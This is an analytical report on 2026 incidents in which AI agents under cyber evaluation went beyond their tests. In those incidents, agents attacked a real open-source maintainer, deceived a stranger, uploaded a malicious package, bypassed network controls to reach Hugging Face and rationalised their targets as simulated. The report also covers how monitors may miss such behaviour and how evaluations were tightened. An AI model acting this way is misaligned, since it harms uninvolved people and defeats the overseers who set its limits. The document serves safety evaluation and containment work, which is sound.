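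This was mainly a failure of the test environment. The model attacked the target it was told to attack, and its instructions wrongly described that target as simulated. The AISI agent chose its own target and deceived a stranger to reach it, which is much harder to attribute to a faulty test environment.

Irregular also reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same environment. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and attributed them to a misconfigured third-party test environment, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Kumari reports that Meta blamed a third party's testing error for an incident that month in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a flaw in a real website and altered the site's database. Both descriptions fit Irregular's environment, but neither CNA nor Kumari names the tester.

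One of Anthropic's cases is closer to AISI's. As Kumari describes it, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Security scanners installed the package, which exposed credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. A configuration error gave the model the opportunity, but it should have stopped when it saw evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found that it instead kept treating its surroundings as a simulation.

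### Which safeguards were missing

The type of safeguard lowered matters because a model with its classifiers switched off should still have some learned restraint, while a helpful-only model may have lost it. Only AISI's incident has a clear public description of what was switched off.

| Test | Models involved | How they reached the internet | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI allowed it | Cyber classifiers off, safety training kept |
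| Irregular's tests for OpenAI | OpenAI models, unnamed | Configuration error | Reduced, but OpenAI doesn't specify which |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Claude models, including Mythos 5 | Configuration error | Not described by CNA or Kumari |
| Meta's incident | Muse Spark 1.1 | Third party's error | Not described by Kumari |
| OpenAI's test that reached Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Agents got past the controls | "Some safeguards intentionally reduced" |

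Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym in an isolated research environment. The models found a way onto the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. The word "safeguards" is too vague to establish whether the models were helpful-only.

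OpenAI's agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas AISI's agents used access they already had and never tried to break out of their virtual machines. Stricter network settings would probably have prevented the AISI incident, but OpenAI needed controls that could withstand an attack from inside.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The article doesn't describe the versions involved, so those cases don't resolve the question either.

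### Why safety training didn't stop Mythos 5

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the attack on the open-source project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine affected Mythos 5 runs. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

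*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examines whether better information would have stopped the model. During long tasks, agents periodically replace their full history with a short summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model carry on, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the target.

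After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

The experiment may exaggerate how readily the model would ignore its operator. The edited summaries still came from a session in which the model was about to attack, so it had to weigh the new facts against an existing plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on a task normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary. Still, ignorance does not easily explain the gap between the model's answers and its actions. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

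Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task biases the conclusion. For example, the model inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

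The evidence depends heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. AISI also couldn't confirm the cause because it didn't have the necessary details of Mythos 5's training.

The finding is also a problem for monitoring. Anthropic says that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier analysis of its own Mythos 5 incident, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The statements concern different incidents and perhaps different monitors, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a monitor should check what an agent is connecting to instead of relying on its explanation.

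### What this implies for helpful-only models

The AISI incident shows that safety training doesn't reliably keep an agent within its task. AISI didn't test a helpful-only version, so the incident doesn't show how much worse one would have behaved.

There is some reason to expect a model without safety training to behave worse. In later simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models decided against attacking outsiders. Several, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If safety training produced that reasoning, a version without it might lose its main reason not to attack. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so removing its safety training might change less.

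In Anthropic's audit, by contrast, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 behaved much like the original. But the audit's cases were short, while AISI's worst agent spent 34 hours on its attack, according to The Hacker News. The audit couldn't have detected behaviour that emerges only after many hours of failure.

The most useful evidence would come from running the helpful-only and finished versions of the same model through a long simulated hacking task. Until someone publishes that comparison, evaluators should assume that a helpful-only agent is at least as likely as the finished one to act outside the test's limits. This assumption matters mostly for agents with tools and a network connection. A helpful-only model that answers a biologist's questions in a chat window has no way to act on real systems.

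### What changed after the incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and a review of how it designs tests, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

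AISI (2026) also set out the stricter principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July setup did not meet that standard because it let the agents contact anyone on the internet.

AISI also searched for incidents it might have missed. By August, it had scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It had arranged for METR to review the July incident independently, and in late October it was sharing the transcripts with METR.

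Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. It announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. CNA reports that the company had built a new classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

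This kind of filter suits capability tests because it checks only for attempts to leave the test. Unlike an ordinary cyber classifier, it can stay on without hiding a model's hacking skill. A developer could also use it with a helpful-only model.

Meta said it would require independent verification that test environments are isolated, have someone review the scenarios beforehand, and keep real companies' names out of them. That would address the coincidence of names in Irregular's test if someone also checks invented names against real domains.

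In August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It was also to set expectations for monitoring, handling credentials and stopping a test. Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on containment and safe cyber testing, and OpenAI planned to take part.

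OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration in September and briefly gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier training, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

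Governments and scientists have begun to ask for common standards. Kumari describes an open letter in which around 400 scientists called for a registry of serious incidents and for developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) called for new technical practices, partly because risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. AISI said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements. The Australian government has also published guidance on *Securing AI testing environments*.

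### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also developed a way to study the July behaviour while keeping real people and systems out of the model's reach. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's model five times on each of 100 invented hacking challenges, again with the cyber classifiers off.

Most runs began with a summary of a long session in which every attempt had failed. The instructions listed the networks that Astra was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, but another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, was inventing the result of every command. The researchers recorded how far Astra went towards attacking an outside open-source project. The final stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it.

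Astra reached that stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran a similar test on eight models, all with their cyber classifiers off. One was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI before its release.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code, first test | Same stage, later test | Stated that its tool results were fabricated, later test |
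|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not tested | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Not tested | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not tested | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | Under 10% |

These percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use. The researchers wrote scenarios that were likely to provoke the behaviour, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. But some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

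#### What simulation makes possible

Because a simulated attack harms nobody, researchers can repeat it hundreds of times and change one detail. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Explicit limits are worth adding to any test, but one failure in about twelve runs is still far too many if the agent can reach real people.

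In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always replied with a standard message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. Many agent tests use automatic replies like this one. A safer reply would say that nobody is available to approve anything outside the stated limits.

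#### What simulation loses

A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely than one that believes its targets are real, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra sometimes gave this justification, and it correctly spotted some of the simulator's mistakes. But it also reported mistakes that weren't there, and in one run it called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. Astra attacked some targets even after describing them as probably real, so its suspicion that it was in a simulation can't explain all of its behaviour.

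A model can also look safer than it is if it suspects that it is being tested. The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's caution seems right, because its test can't separate the two explanations.

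Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, but they were real. A model that attacks whenever it believes a target is fake is safe only if it is good at telling fake targets from real ones.

Simulation is also a poor way to measure hacking skill. When a language model invents the response to each command, an attack can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to real software, so evaluators still need working systems to measure that skill. They could build private copies of code-hosting sites and other services on a closed network, which would cost more than a simulation but give the model fewer errors to notice.
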